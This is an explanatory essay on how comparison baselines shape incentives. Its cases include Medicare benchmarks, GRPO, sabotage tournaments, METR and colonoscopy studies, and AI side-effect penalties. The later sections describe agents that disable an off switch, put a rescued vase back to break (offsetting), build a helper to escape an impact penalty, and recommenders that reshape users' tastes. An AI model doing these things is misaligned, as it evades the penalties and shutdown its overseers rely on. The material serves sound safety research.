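*Regional Benchmarking or Regional Bonus?*, published in the US managed care journal AJMC, gives the example of a provider group with 30% of a region's patients. The group spends $9,000 per patient, while other providers spend $10,000. The regional average includes the group's own patients, so it is $9,700, and the group appears to be $700 cheaper instead of $1,000. The same dilution applies when CMS updates the benchmark for regional cost growth.

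| Group's share of patients | Credit for each 1% saved | Real saving needed for 3% credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0.80% | 3.75% |
| 30% | 0.70% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 6.0% |

Because a group earns no bonus until its credited savings pass a minimum, dilution can leave it with no bonus for real savings. AJMC's *CMS Can Seize Opportunities to Fix the Rural Glitch* (2021) estimates that a group with a 20% share earns over $4 million less in five years than an otherwise identical group with 5%. Dilution also reduces penalties, since a group that spends more raises its own benchmark. Both articles argue for changes that would benefit the groups, so the dollar estimate deserves some caution, but the percentages follow from the formula.

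### Leaving the agent out

The direct remedy is to compare the agent with Z alone, known as a leave-one-out average. A designer who knows the full average R can recover it:

Z = (R − wV) / (1 − w).

In the Medicare example, this is (9,700 − 0.3 × 9,000) / 0.7 = $10,000. CMS outlined such a calculation in 2021 and, according to AJMC, already had the data for it. The only specific reason CMS had given for counting the group's patients was that some rural areas would have too few other patients.

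For agreements that begin in 2024 or later, CMS instead ties a third of each benchmark update to a national growth forecast that stays fixed for the five-year agreement, according to its *Calendar Year (CY) 2023 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2022). The other two-thirds still comes from a blend of national and regional growth. This reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. Even if that blend were wholly regional, a group with half the market would need to save 4.5% instead of 6% for a 3% credit in the update.

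The regional average used to judge a group leaves out that group but still includes its neighbours, so if several groups in a region save money, the average falls for all of them. No group can prevent this by saving less itself, so each still has a reason to save. But their bonuses shrink, and some may leave the programme.

Regulators can use the same idea for monopolies. A firm has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator sets its price according to them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

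Suppose a firm can spend $2 million a year to cut its other costs by $3 million. If its permitted revenue follows its own costs, revenue falls by $3 million and the firm loses the $2 million it spent. If revenue follows the average costs of this firm and one other, the firm keeps only $1.5 million of the saving and still loses money. If revenue follows the other firm's costs alone, the firm keeps the full $3 million and makes a net gain of $1 million. Once both firms have made the cut, their permitted revenues fall and customers benefit.

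In Shleifer's model, each firm chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. The method also extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Shleifer compared it to how Medicare pays hospitals according to each patient's diagnosis group.

### The group mean in GRPO

As in Medicare, GRPO compares each answer with an average that includes the answer itself. In a group of G answers, each answer's weight in the average is w = 1/G. With eight answers, the score before division by the standard deviation is 7/8 of what it would be if the average left that answer out.

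The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, as both *Dr. Kernel* and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) point out. This shrinkage matters much less here than a lower credit does in Medicare. A health-care group may have to spend money to achieve a saving, so a lower credit can make the saving not worth pursuing. For a model in training, a smaller gradient in the same direction has the same effect as a smaller learning rate, which the developer chooses anyway.

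According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the only step in GRPO that changes the objective is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and the model is right with probability p. In large groups, a prompt's weight in training is p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The division therefore raises the weight of a prompt the model solves 5% of the time from 19% to 44% of the weight of one it solves half the time. In a test on 6,000 simulated prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled.

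The argument that the group mean is harmless assumes that one answer does not affect another's reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that break this assumption, such as bonuses for giving varied answers. In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus for being different. Subtracting one reward from the other removes the bonus, so it has no effect on training.

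For a group of K answers, they proved that the expected update follows

own reward + α × effect on the other answers' rewards, with α = −1/(K − 1).

Maximising the group's total reward would require α to be +1. Because α is negative, an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the others. Leave-one-out averages have the same α, so they do not help. Larger groups help only partly. A bonus for differences between pairs of answers keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, but the fraction never reaches half.

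Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which applies a difference reward to each answer y_k:

A_k = K [r̄(group) − r̄(group without y_k)].

Here r̄ is the mean reward, recalculated as if y_k had never been in the group. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, and rewarded it for matching the spread of opinion there. The table shows the squared error on new questions (lower is better).

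| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The untrained model's error was 0.197, so GRPO with groups of two made the error much worse. The model trained this way gave nearly the same answer every time, usually the majority view. Training with no baseline gave an error of 0.131, which confirms that the comparison caused the damage.

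On open-ended prompts, GRPO with groups of two reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. But the GRPO model's first answer scored higher for quality, at 9.04 against 8.51, so a developer whose users see only one answer might prefer it. Team-GRPO's updates also had 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of leave-one-out updates in groups of four or more.

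### The causal-diagram test

Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, an agent can have an incentive to control the comparator only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram leads from the agent's action, through the comparator, to the agent's score.

In Medicare, one such chain runs from a group's spending to the regional average, then to the group's benchmark and bonus. Leaving the group's own patients out of the average cuts that chain. But if neighbouring doctors copy the group's cheaper treatments, the group still affects the average through their spending. Similarly, in GRPO with a diversity bonus, an answer affects the other answers' rewards, and through them the leave-one-out average. A designer who checks only whether the formula for C includes the agent's own result would miss both indirect effects.

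A 5% share and a 50% share look alike in such a diagram. A simple bound helps with this. Let a* be the action with the best result and â the action with the best score. Since â scores at least as well as a*,

V(a*) − V(â) ≤ C(a*) − C(â).

If the agent's choices can change C by at most δ, maximizing the score instead of the result lowers the result by at most δ. In the original minutes-saved example, the assistant could change unaided times by 15 minutes, and aided staff took 10 minutes longer with the slow setting than with the fast one.

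An agent scored on V − C would always benefit from a lower C, even if it has no means of lowering it. The safeguard therefore depends on the agent being unable to affect the comparator. If the employer later moves staff between the two offices, or gives the other office the assistant, the vendor gains an incentive to lower C. Designers need to redraw the diagram after such changes.

### The cost of distance

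A comparator far enough away to be safe may share fewer of the agent's conditions. Suppose luck contributes variance σ² to both V and C, with correlation ρ between the two contributions. The variance of V − C is then 2σ²(1 − ρ). The designer can instead subtract a fraction β of C, which does not change the agent's best action because the agent still cannot affect βC. The variance is smallest when β = ρ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²).

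| Correlation ρ | Variance of V − C | Variance with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20σ² | 0.19σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.60σ² | 0.96σ² |

If a nearby office has a correlation of 0.9 and one in another city has 0.2, an employer who subtracts the full comparator needs eight times as many independent measurements from the distant office to get the same precision. Subtracting the best fraction β of each comparator instead reduces this to about five times.

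Even a close comparator cancels shared conditions only if the designer measures both sides in the same way. In 2021, Medicare capped the increase in patients' recorded illness that it would recognise for a group at 3% over five years, but had no cap for the region. AJMC describes a case in which costs and recorded illness both rise by 6% in a group and in its region. The group's adjusted costs then rise by 3%, while the region's do not change.

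CMS's national growth forecast involves the same trade-off between safety and fit. A provider group's savings cannot change the forecast during the group's agreement, but the forecast may not match local costs. AJMC reported that NAACOS, an association of these groups, expected the forecast to harm more than a third of them. CMS added a limit on the extra losses the forecast could cause. It also kept the power to give the forecast less weight in unforeseen circumstances, which would make the benchmark depend more on regional spending again.

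## What agents do when they can affect the comparator

In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear modelled a contest in which people can improve their rank by working harder or by sabotaging their rivals. A contestant's output is his effort plus luck, minus the sabotage that hits him. If the winner earns Δ more than each loser, a contestant increases both activities until

marginal cost of effort = Δ × the rise in his chance of winning from one more unit of his own output,

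marginal cost of sabotage = Δ × the rise in his chance of winning from one unit less of his rivals' output.

A worker who is paid by rank gains exactly as much from reducing every rival's output by one unit as from raising his own by one unit. He therefore puts in some effort and commits some sabotage, unless even the first act of sabotage would leave him worse off. A larger gap between prizes increases both effort and sabotage. Lazear concluded that where workers can harm each other, firms may do better with smaller pay differences, even though workers then put in less effort.

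### Sabotage in the laboratory and in judo

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested the model on 336 students in Germany. In each group of four, one student acted as employer and set the prizes, and the other three competed. A competitor chose an effort level e, at a cost of e²/70, and a sabotage level s, at a cost of s²/20. Sabotage cut the output of both rivals by s, and luck added or removed up to 60 units. In equilibrium, one more unit of either activity raises the chance of winning by 1/120, so

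2e/70 = Δ/120 and 2s/20 = Δ/120,

which gives e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

With a prize gap of 120, each of three competitors would choose 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each would lose 10 units to each of two rivals, so average output would be 15, and sabotage would destroy more than half of what effort produces. With five competitors and the same costs, each would still choose 10 units of sabotage, but it would hit four rivals instead of two. Each would therefore lose 40 units, and average output would be −5.

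The prediction changes if agents must attack rivals one at a time. Taking a unit from one of m equal rivals brings only 1/m of the gain from taking a unit from each of them, so attacking a single rival is most tempting when there are few rivals.

Over 30 rounds, effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as the model predicts. When the employer raised total pay without changing the gap, students worked harder but did not cut their sabotage. In the main version of the experiment, the instructions used neutral words and called the two activities A and B. When the instructions instead referred to employees and "sabotage", students sabotaged significantly less, although it cost them the same. They also sabotaged less when the group could exchange messages, because groups agreed on equal prizes and higher output. Each group stayed together for all 30 rounds, which may have made such agreements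 easier to keep than they would be among strangers.

Contestants can also distort how a rival's work is measured. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) ran experiments in which participants did real work, and found that tournaments increased effort only when participants could not influence how their competitors' output was assessed. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, participants who expected others to mark them down worked less, so comparison can reduce output even before anyone commits sabotage.

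Sabotage is hard to study outside the laboratory because people hide it, but some of it is visible in judo, where competitors can break up an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way. A rule change in 2009 created one way to do this with no downside. In a dataset of 1,422 World Championship fights, such acts increased greatly after the change. Weaker competitors were more likely to commit them, and stronger ones were more likely to be the targets. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in how athletes fought, but the increase is what Lazear's model predicts when the downside of sabotage shrinks. Because the best contestants lose the most, the choice of targets also matters to anyone who uses rank to measure ability.

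### Holding back together

A group can lower its comparator without harming anyone's work if its members all slow down. Suppose a farm pays each fruit picker

w × (own output / average output).

If everyone picks half as much, the average also halves and everyone's pay stays at w. With 40 equally fast pickers, one who speeds up by 1% raises his own pay by about 0.975% and lowers the other 39's combined pay by the same amount. Each picker can earn more by working faster, but if they all do, they get more tired for the same pay.

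Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied workers at a British fruit farm that switched from relative pay to piece rates, a fixed sum for each kilogram. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates, and picking quality did not fall. Workers who cared only about their own pay would have had nearly the same reason to work fast under both schemes, so self-interest alone cannot explain such a large change. But under relative pay, the workers held back less than they would have if they had valued their colleagues' pay as highly as their own.

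The farm changed the pay scheme for everyone during one season, so riper fruit or greater experience might explain part of the rise. But neither would easily explain why workers under relative pay held back more when their friends were working beside them, and only when they could see one another's work. Under piece rates, the presence of friends made no difference. Because the effect depended on seeing one another's work, it suggests that the pickers were enforcing an agreement to hold back rather than simply being kind.

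### Choosing the comparison

An agent that can't change any comparator may still be able to choose among several. Company boards often set a chief executive's pay based on what a group of peer companies pay theirs, so the executive benefits from high-paying peers. If ten possible peers pay from $4 million to $13 million in steps of $1 million, their median is $8.5 million, but the median of the five highest-paying is $11 million. When a bonus depends on beating other companies' share returns, the executive benefits from peers with low returns.

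Since 2006, US regulators have required listed companies to name the peer companies they use as benchmarks for executive pay. In a 2010 study of these disclosures, Michael Faulkender and Jun Yang found that companies tended to choose peers with highly paid chief executives, even after accounting for size, industry and movements of executives between firms. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that chief executives influence the comparison they benefit from.

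The defence is that the chosen peers are real rivals for the same managers. A board with an unusually able chief executive should look at the companies that might hire her away, and those companies probably pay well. Ana Albuquerque, Gus De Franco and Rodrigo Verdi argued in 2013 that most of the link between highly paid peers and high pay is a reward for talent. Their argument is hard to settle because nobody observes talent directly, but it means that a list of well-paid peers is not enough to show self-dealing.

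AI developers choose comparators when they decide which older or rival models to test against a new one. This choice can mislead even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good models and reports only the comparison with the lowest scorer. If the scores have normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low. Checking each result for tampering would find nothing wrong, because the developer has not worsened any model's result.

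### PAIRED and the gap between two learners

Some training methods are designed to let one system shape the comparison. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a designer that lays out practice tasks, such as mazes, and two learners that attempt them. The developer wants to train one learner, the protagonist, and uses the other, the antagonist, for comparison.

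The designer should find tasks that the protagonist fails but could learn to solve. Rewarding it simply for the protagonist's failures would lead it to build impossible mazes. PAIRED therefore rewards it for the protagonist's regret, V* − V_P. The best possible result, V*, is usually unknown, so PAIRED replaces it with the antagonist's result, V_A:

estimated regret = V_A − V_P.

The designer and the antagonist get more reward when the estimated gap between the two learners widens, and the protagonist gets more when it narrows. An impossible maze gives the designer no reward, because both learners fail and there is no gap.

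The estimate is lower than true regret by V* − V_A, the gap between the antagonist's result and the best possible one. The table lists made-up scores for four mazes.

| Maze | Best possible | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Suited to the antagonist's habits | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
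| Suited to the protagonist's habits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The protagonist has most to learn from the second maze, but the designer's reward for it is no higher than for an impossible one. The designer's reward is highest for the third maze, where the two learners happen to perform differently. Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three systems reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may not reach that equilibrium. Minqi Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in a simulated car-racing task, the designer exploited the antagonist's particular strengths and drew simpler tracks as training went on.

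If a developer can calculate the best result, for example with a shortest-path program for a maze, using that result as the comparator removes the error. The designer still affects the comparison, as intended, but it can then raise its score only by finding tasks on which the protagonist falls short of that result.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A comparator can also shift because people respond to the technology being tested, even if nobody is trying to change the score. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it timed programmers. In its first study, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

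METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

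METR does not trust these estimates. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

Random assignment does not correct for tasks that never enter the study. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 4 hours with or without AI, and the other half take 10 hours without it and 5 with it. Across all the tasks, AI cuts the average from 7 hours to 4.5, a saving of 36%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the averages become 6 hours without AI and 4.33 with it, and the measured saving falls to 28%. If she withholds all of them, it falls to zero. She has more reason to withhold these tasks as AI gets better at them.

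It is hard to attribute the whole shift to AI for two reasons. First, METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off. METR considers developers' higher expectations of AI the main cause, but it bases this on interviews and surveys because pay and expectations changed at the same time. Second, the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected AI to help most, and METR's first study showed that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. That is likely if expectations follow real gains even loosely, but the data don't show by how much.

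*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for differences between tasks and developers. The estimate uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure and is not meant as a best guess.

METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, and going back to giving every developer a fixed task. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks enter the comparison, though developers could still decline to take part. If each developer worked entirely with or entirely without AI, they would also withhold fewer tasks, but METR expects more developers would refuse to take part.

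### Doctors before and after AI

In the METR study, the comparator shifted because people and tasks were missing, but a comparator can also shift because the same people perform differently. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date.

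The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate without the software fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. With the software, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared results with and without AI during the later months would therefore see a gain of about 3 percentage points, while one that had frozen the earlier rate as its baseline would see a loss of about 3 points. Either 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in unaided detection is larger than chance would usually produce.

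Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the results of randomised trials. A review of 20 trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If regular use of AI had already made the doctors in the control groups worse at detection, part of that gain would come from a worse comparator. Nobody has shown that this happened.

The fall could have other causes, since the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 procedures in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The later patients may have differed in ways the records missed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but *Augmentation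 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, still lists time trends, season and patient mix as possible explanations.

Detection with AI in the later period was also below the earlier unaided rate. If heavier workloads or different patients reduced detection both with and without AI, then comparing the two within the later months is fair, and AI helped slightly. If the doctors had come to depend on the software, the same comparison misses the harm to their unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues could have separated these explanations better by including similar centres that never received the software. If unaided detection had fallen there too, AI could not have been the only cause.

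*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
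|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. Any loss may therefore disappear once AI is gone. The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The periods were also months apart, so the inexperienced doctors may have gained skill through practice while losing some through reliance on AI.

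A lower unaided rate might not be harmful if doctors always have AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors may focus less on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter accepts that this becomes unsafe if doctors can no longer cope when the software fails, and recommends tracking performance with and without AI separately. In a reply, three of the Polish study's researchers described the study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

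### Which routes an influence-proof comparator closes

Comparing workers with people at another site, whose work they can't harm or mark down, would remove the gain from sabotage. It would also have removed the fruit pickers' reason to hold back, because working faster would no longer have reduced their colleagues' pay. The safeguard would fail if each site were the benchmark for the other and workers at both could agree to slow down.

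An agent that chooses its comparator can get an inflated score even if it cannot influence any of the options. As with a frozen baseline, someone with no stake in the result should choose the comparator before seeing the results.

A comparator based on work done without AI can be hard to maintain. The METR study suggests that people may stop volunteering to work without AI once they find it useful. An employer who wants such a comparator should collect unaided results early, on fixed tasks.

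The findings on developers and doctors apply fairly directly to AI systems scored against unaided humans. The comparator shifts because of human habits and preferences, so this can happen whatever the system's goals or training.

The sabotage experiments are a weaker guide to trained systems. Training can favour sabotage that raises the score, so that part of Lazear's reasoning carries over, but the amount of sabotage may differ. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's formulas, halving the cost of sabotage doubles the amount, and a trained system may lose almost nothing by sabotaging unless its developers penalise it. Students sabotaged less when the instructions called it sabotage. A language model trained on human writing might also respond to the word, but these experiments did not test language models.

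The pickers' restraint may be the finding least likely to apply to models. The pickers could work less hard if everyone slowed down, and they could check that the others did. Under GRPO, the scores of the answers in a group always sum to zero, and giving worse answers saves the model no effort unless the reward also penalises length or computing time. Models that share a task, can observe one another and are penalised in this way would be closer to the pickers' position.

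## Comparing with a world in which the agent does nothing

An employer may have no similar office to use as a comparator, especially once every office has the assistant. The employer can then only use a counterfactual comparator, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant. An agent cannot affect a world in which it never acted, but the designer has to decide what "doing nothing" means and work out what would have followed.

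Researchers have studied these comparators mainly as a way to limit side effects. A robot that earns points only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. Designers cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty for changing the world:

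total reward = r − β d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures the distance between them. The agent does well by staying close to the comparator instead of beating it. With the weight β, it can still make changes that the task needs. If breaking something loses 5 points, a robot will not break a vase to save time worth 1 point, but it will break eggs for an omelette worth 50.

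The designer can choose the baseline state in three main ways.

| Baseline | Baseline state | Do the agent's earlier actions change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | No |
| Inaction since the start | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | No |
| One-step inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Yes |

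The starting state is a frozen baseline. One-step inaction, which Krakovna and colleagues call stepwise inaction, amounts to re-basing after every action.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show the faults of each baseline. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and touching the dish does not get it there sooner. Once the customer has eaten, the world cannot return to its starting state. An agent with the starting-state baseline may therefore interfere by taking the dish off the belt, to avoid a penalty for something the customer would have done. Similarly, an assistant that lost points for any change in staff skill since its arrival would have a reason to stop people from learning on their own.

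Both inaction baselines avoid interference, because the customer eats the sushi in those worlds too.

In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline of inaction since the start is a world in which the agent never acted and the vase broke, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is safe. It can score higher by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

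Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline, and an episode lasts 20 steps. An agent that saves the vase at once and then leaves it alone ends with about 30 points. If it instead puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline after 5 steps, it ends with 45.

One-step inaction removes this gain. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it alone brings no further penalty.

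A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, however. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, skipping the agent's latest action would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures. With these projections, called inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

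### Which combinations failed

The results also depend on how the designer measures distance. Krakovna and colleagues compared three measures. Unreachability is high when the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state. Attainable utility measures how far the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all possible states:

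d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where N is the number of states and R(s; x), which runs from 0 to 1, is how easily the agent can get from s to x.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. With all three whole, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the distance is 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so the distance is 0.875. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so under that measure an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the others.

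Some versions of these measures counted only irreversible changes, while others also counted changes that take time to undo. The versions also differed in whether they counted any change or only losses. The table shows where the agents failed. In the Box world, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which it cannot recover the box. In the off-switch world, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal.

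| World | Starting state | Inaction since the start | One-step inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility took the dish | No failures | No failures |
| Vase | No failures | Five of eight versions put the vase back | No failures |
| Box | Unreachability failed | Unreachability failed | Unreachability failed |
| Off switch | No failures | Three of eight versions disabled it | No result |

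In the Vase world, a sixth version put the vase back in some runs. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed the Sushi test only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

The three versions that disabled the off switch counted only losses. If the agent does nothing, the switch stops it and it can reach very little, so disabling the switch gives the agent more options than the baseline. A penalty on losses does not count that gain. Counting any change solved this problem but led to offsetting in the Vase world. None of the eight versions passed all four tests when the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing since the start.

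The best possible score was 1, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so the faults there came mostly from the penalty. The researchers chose β separately for each test, using the agent's performance on what the designer truly wanted, which designers of real systems usually cannot measure. The failures are more informative than the successes because they occurred even with the best β the researchers tried. The agents also had a perfect model of what would follow from inaction, which a designer would not have outside a simulation.

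### Effects already in motion

Krakovna later described a drawback of one-step inaction. Suppose an agent earns a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent immediately receives a penalty, which is the same whether or not it brakes later. From then on, the car hits the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision brings no further penalty. Braking probably does, because it changes the outcome. Raising β doesn't help, because the agent never sets off if the penalty is large enough, and otherwise it sets off with no reason to stop.

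If the agent had done nothing since the start, the car would never have moved and the pedestrian would be unharmed. An agent with that baseline is penalized for hitting the pedestrian and can avoid the penalty by braking. Braking is offsetting because it cancels an effect of the agent's earlier action. Offsetting is useful when it undoes harm, but it can also undo the task, as in the Vase world. With a one-step inaction baseline, the agent has no incentive for either kind of offsetting.

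Krakovna suggested using a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, and changing the task reward so that the agent keeps receiving it for as long as the task remains done. If the agent in the Vase world earned 3 points for each step on which the vase was safe and lost 1 point for differing from the baseline, it would leave the vase off the belt. This requires the designer to say what the task should achieve, which is easier than listing everything the agent should not disturb. If the designer can't write such a reward, they can instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

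Inaction can also be a poor standard in itself. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a driving agent judged against one-step inaction would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would then need to define a sensible default for every task.

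### Building a helper

In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong described another way an agent can avoid a penalty based on one-step inaction. The agent builds a second machine to pursue the same reward, then does nothing itself. From then on, its behaviour matches the inaction it is compared with, so its penalty is zero whatever the second machine does.

One commenter objected that the rollouts would include the helper's later actions, so the agent would incur a penalty for them when it built the helper. The reply was that the agent would incur this penalty only once, and that it might be smaller than the penalty for doing the task itself. Building a helper can therefore incur a penalty, but the penalty may be too small to deter the agent.

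A baseline of inaction since the start is more robust because it does not depend on anything the agent does. A penalty on changes to the world also counts changes made by a helper. But attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve, and a helper can exploit that.

In one of Armstrong's toy worlds, the agent starts eight moves from a red button and is penalized whenever it could reach the button in fewer than eight. To avoid the penalty, it must take a winding 28-move route to its goal. A helper can go straight to the goal in 9 moves, since the helper's position does not change how quickly the agent could reach the button. Building the helper is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 moves and incurs no penalty. This works only if the helper does not take orders, because an agent that could send it to the button would count as able to press the button itself.

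An AI agent that can schedule a program to run later already has a simple version of this option. A designer who relies on an inaction baseline should therefore measure changes to the world, whoever makes them, not only changes in the agent's own abilities.

### Removing the gain from one kind of effect

A side-effect penalty discourages change in general. The path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues proposed instead remove what the agent gains from changing particular variables. They are meant for variables that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues call delicate. To score an action a, the designer gives the delicate variables Z the values they would have had under a default action ā:

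score(a) = U(a, Z_ā).

Here U is the usual measure of success, and the score counts all other effects of the action a as normal. Because Z_ā does not depend on a, the causal diagram for the score has no chain of arrows from the action through Z, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

In the minutes-saved example, the delicate variable is the staff's skill. The employer would compare the time staff take using the assistant with the time they would now take if it had never been introduced.

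Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route, which runs beside a river, would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns the 10 points.

Now suppose the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at "on the path" when scoring the agent's plans. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because in the calculation the person is still blocking the path. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

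The agent will still take the short way if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, because the calculation then starts with the path clear. To show this, the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after deducting 11 points for each barge, a penalty that was not part of its training reward. The ordinary agent, which always barged, scored −1 after the same deduction.

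The example also shows that the protection is narrow, since an agent with no reason to push the person in may still have no reason to help them out. An agent penalized relative to inaction since the start might pull the person out if it could, because in that baseline the person never fell in.

### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated systems that recommend articles to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. During training, copies of the most successful recommenders regularly replaced the least successful ones. This favoured recommenders that made users' tastes more predictable.

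The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty, on the view that it may earn loyalty through good service. They tried three ways of filling in the tastes users would have had. One kept tastes at their starting values, one changed them by a fixed rule, and one simulated how they would have developed under random recommendations.

All three slowed the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The version that simulated random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

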